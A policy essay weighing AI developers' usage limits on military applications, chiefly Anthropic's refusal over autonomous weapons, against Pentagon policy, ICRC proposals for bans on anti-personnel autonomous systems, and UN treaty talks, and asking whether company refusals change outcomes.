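No rule in the table prohibits a model from ranking targets for an officer to approve. PPC Land reports that Amodei estimates Anthropic supports 98 to 99 percent of potential military applications. Fortune (2026) reported five days before his February statement that the company also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses, which might have ruled out producing a list of bombing targets. But Amodei named only two exceptions, and the court that examined Anthropic's terms described the same two, so a wider ban probably did not apply to the Pentagon.

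Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also excludes decision-support tools. States discuss such tools in separate talks on military AI. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the options at a 2026 meeting in Geneva included a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Participants reached no consensus, and Russia opposed anything binding. The fewest rules therefore apply to the use that matters most today, since armed forces already use AI models in targeting.

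### What an abort button changes

Most of the unclear answers concern the swarm. According to an article in Just Security, some of the confusion in this debate comes from the term "autonomous weapons", which has no settled meaning, and the press coverage of Anthropic's limit supports this. DW reported that Amodei objected to weapons "without a human in ultimate control", and a supervisor who can abort might count as that human. PPC Land described weapons that attack "without any human in the decision loop", which could include the swarm, because nobody takes part in choosing the vehicles. Amodei's own wording, about taking humans out of the loop "entirely", is closer to DW's version. Anthropic's bid in the drone-swarm contest also suggests that the company considers an abort button sufficient, though the account of the bid comes from one unnamed person.

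OpenAI's limit applies to the swarm only if an existing rule requires human control of it, and Google's only if the supervision is not "appropriate". The Pentagon's directive is clearer. It treats the swarm as an autonomous weapon even with a supervisor, and requires senior review because the swarm is used to attack rather than defend.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also require a supervisor, on top of its other limits. It warns that the drones in a complex swarm can behave together in ways that nobody planned, so a commander can estimate only the probability of different results. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature. If so, they would be unlawful even if they were supervised and used only against tanks.

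The underlying disagreement is about what makes a weapon acceptable. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon's definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role in choosing targets. The companies' limits work similarly. The Red Cross also considers what kind of target the weapon attacks and whether the person who launched it could foresee what it would do.

### Missile defence and drones that hunt people

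The case for exempting the ship's gun would be weaker if a language model controlled it. In the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report on governments' views, several states argued for exempting some missile defences, partly because their software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same response. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so that argument would no longer hold.

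The ICRC also names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples of the unpredictable systems it would ban, though how far this goes is unclear. Much of the paper's concern is with software that keeps changing after launch, which a model with fixed weights does not do. But the ICRC also objects to software whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain, which fairly describes today's large models. Its proposal could therefore allow the gun with its present software but ban it with a language model, while the companies' limits would probably allow both.

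Whether "any lawful use" covers a hunter drone depends on who interprets the law. According to the ICRC, a commander must judge before launch whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, since nobody will make that judgment later. Because a person's status can change quickly, the ICRC thinks using autonomous weapons against people is "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with the existing duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. On that reading, a contract for any lawful use would already exclude most hunter drones. But the Pentagon would apply its own reading, and its directive allows autonomous weapons that select people as targets, provided senior officials have approved the weapons.

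### A permanent ban and a conditional refusal

None of the companies' limits treats people differently from objects, which is the main distinction in the Red Cross proposal. Amodei says he worries about a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". The Red Cross is also concerned about enemy soldiers trying to surrender. A drone that reliably recognised enemy uniforms might meet Amodei's reliability condition and still kill a soldier who was trying to surrender.

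Anthropic's limit would lapse once models were reliable enough and proper oversight existed, whereas the Red Cross wants its ban on anti-personnel systems to be permanent, partly for ethical reasons and partly because of the history of earlier weapons. It argues that the most successful bans came before armies had fielded the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. With landmines, states agreed on restrictions in 1980, tightened them in 1996 and mostly turned to a full ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the mines had done enormous harm. If this history is a guide, Anthropic's refusal would end at the worst time, when the weapon had begun to work well and armies would be least willing to give it up.

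The historical argument has a weakness, however, because states may have given up blinding lasers early for lack of interest, whereas the major powers clearly want autonomous drones. The history of mines supports the Red Cross better on another point, by showing that a ban on a weapon that targets people need not stop the development of similar weapons against equipment, since armies can still use anti-vehicle mines.

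A treaty would also cover many more suppliers. A state that gave up hunter drones under a treaty could not use them, whether the software came from Anthropic, a rival, its own engineers or a free download. A company's limit covers only its own models, and only while the contract lasts. Treaties are also harder to leave than company policies are to change. A state that withdraws from the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their customers about a month's notice of their latest policy changes.

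A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the two-year mandate agreed in November does not guarantee a binding text. A company's limit can apply to a government that would never sign a treaty. In November 2025, when the United States voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, its armed forces were using Claude on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. Those terms constrained one of the treaty's main opponents, but only until the Pentagon changed suppliers.

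### What developers have told the United Nations

No major AI developer appears to have endorsed a binding treaty in its own name since these companies began selling language models to armed forces. Google DeepMind came closest in 2018, when it signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which also called on governments to adopt strong international laws against them. Neither DeepMind nor Google seems to have campaigned for such laws since.

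The companies have had chances to take part in the states' discussions. In February 2024 the UN's disarmament office invited industry, states, scientists and campaigners to submit views on lethal autonomous weapons. By the May deadline it had received more than two dozen submissions from civil society and one from the Red Cross, but none from a company. The office planned to post late replies on its website, so a company might have replied afterwards, but there is no sign that a major developer did. No major developer appears to have joined the New York consultations of May 2025 either.

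The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) collects views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, and its only reply from industry is Microsoft's. The company asks for clear international norms that separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, with monitoring or compliance mechanisms "where appropriate". It wants "meaningful human judgment, oversight, and accountability" to remain central to decisions about force. But it does not ask for a treaty, and it recommends voluntary codes of conduct and flexible regulation without "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements".

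This is weak evidence that Microsoft opposes one, because the UN had excluded autonomous weapons from the question. The submission fits the company's older position. In *Microsoft response*, Smith (2018), writing as the company's president, said that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, and acknowledged that AI raises new ethical and policy issues for weapons and war. Microsoft sells to the armed forces and takes part in the debate about rules, but does not make its sales depend on the outcome.

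Industry's most visible work at the UN concerns voluntary standards. *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes a plan by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, for guidelines on matters such as design, testing and support after a sale. The named contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others asked not to be listed, so another AI developer could be among them. Contributing does not commit a company to endorse or follow the guidelines.

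Industry bodies have said little about a treaty. The trade associations that supported Anthropic in court focused mostly on contracts and government procurement. Some smaller companies have spoken more frankly about the technology. Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025) quotes David Sully, head of the London company Advai, on military AI: "We see these systems fail all the time." Arnaud Valli of Comand AI warned that developers could lose touch with the realities of the battlefield, where their programming could lead to deaths.

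The large developers have an obvious reason to stay out of the treaty debate, since their most important military customer opposes a binding treaty. Amodei also sees a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against a foreign enemy, so Anthropic could hardly endorse a permanent ban on all those that target people without contradicting him. The company could still support international rules on testing or supervision, which would address both of his conditions, but his published proposals are for legislation instead.

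### Whether companies should set limits at all

The Pentagon thinks that elected leaders, not companies, should make weapons policy. A supplier that is allowed to forbid a type of weapon might later want a say in which wars its model is used in. If suppliers set different rules, commanders would also have to remember what each model may be used for.

Amodei concedes much of this. In his statement, he calls it the department's "prerogative" to choose contractors that share its vision, and he promises to help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon replaces Claude. Anthropic therefore claimed the right to decide what it sells, which is much less than a right to decide how the United States fights.

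The two arguments for Anthropic's position support different limits. The first is that developers know their models' faults. This is a good reason to take a warning about reliability seriously, especially from a company that loses money by giving it. The argument is less persuasive once the customer can test the model itself, and it would be stronger if Anthropic published the test results behind its warning. Knowing how a model fails also doesn't make a developer an expert on how many drones one person should command. The second argument is Amodei's worry about who controls the weapons. This is a political judgment, which may be why he wants Congress to settle it.

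The other argument, that a company may choose what to sell, supports a refusal on any ground, including a moral one. But it gives nobody else a reason to adopt the same limit, and it would equally support a company's choice to set no limits.

The Pentagon's appeal to democracy is also weakened by the fact that Congress has not decided what human control to require. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what safeguards would apply if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. Elected politicians therefore disagree about the rule the Pentagon wants companies to defer to. A clear statute from Congress would make the objection to company limits much stronger, though a company could still decline to sell.

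Developers also can't entirely avoid influencing policy. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* argues that better definitions will not be enough and that human control must be hardcoded into the weapons. A developer would have to write that code and decide what the software does when the human supervisor doesn't respond.

### Whether refusal achieves anything

A company may be entitled to refuse work and still accomplish nothing if a rival takes it, as OpenAI and Google soon did after Anthropic refused. The Pentagon also plans for refusals. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Having more suppliers reduces what any one of them can achieve by refusing.

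Google's withdrawal from Project Maven similarly changed what the company did for several years without stopping the project. Fortune reports that the staff protest made Google wary of any project to help the defence industry, but Palantir took over the Maven work.

It has also become harder for companies to refuse military uses of their models after a sale. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets the June memorandum as preventing a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. A company that wants a limit will therefore have to get it into the contract before its model is deployed.

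Anthropic's refusal had some effects. The Pentagon spent months replacing Claude, OpenAI published part of its contract, and senators drafted rules on human control. Nobody can show how much of this would have happened without the dispute, but the public would probably have learned less about these contracts. The refusal also had a drawback, since the Pentagon's other suppliers have weaker or unknown limits.

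If Claude were more reliable than its replacements, refusing could lead to more mistaken strikes, which is awkward for a company whose objection is mainly about reliability. Amodei could answer that even the best available model is not good enough, and that supplying it would encourage the Pentagon to field the weapon sooner. He also wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. People often think it is wrong to take part in something harmful even if it will happen without them, and a refusal for that reason does not have to change the outcome. But that reason fits a moral objection to the weapon itself better than it fits Amodei's objection, which better models and oversight would remove.

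Rivals would be less of a problem if all the leading developers refused together, as the staff who signed the February letter wanted. A joint refusal would be fragile, because each company could win the others' contracts by breaking it. Treaties have a similar problem. The ICRC attributes the survival of anti-personnel mines partly to military powers that will not give them up before their potential adversaries do. But a government that joins a treaty can stop all its own suppliers at once, which no company can do to its competitors.

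The effect of even a joint refusal by the leading developers would depend on the weapon. They could not prevent the hunter drone, because it needs only a small vision model, which many firms and armies can train themselves. They have more influence over the swarm directed by spoken orders, because fewer companies have models that can do this well, although downloadable models are likely to catch up. However, what their limits forbid is also least clear for the swarm.
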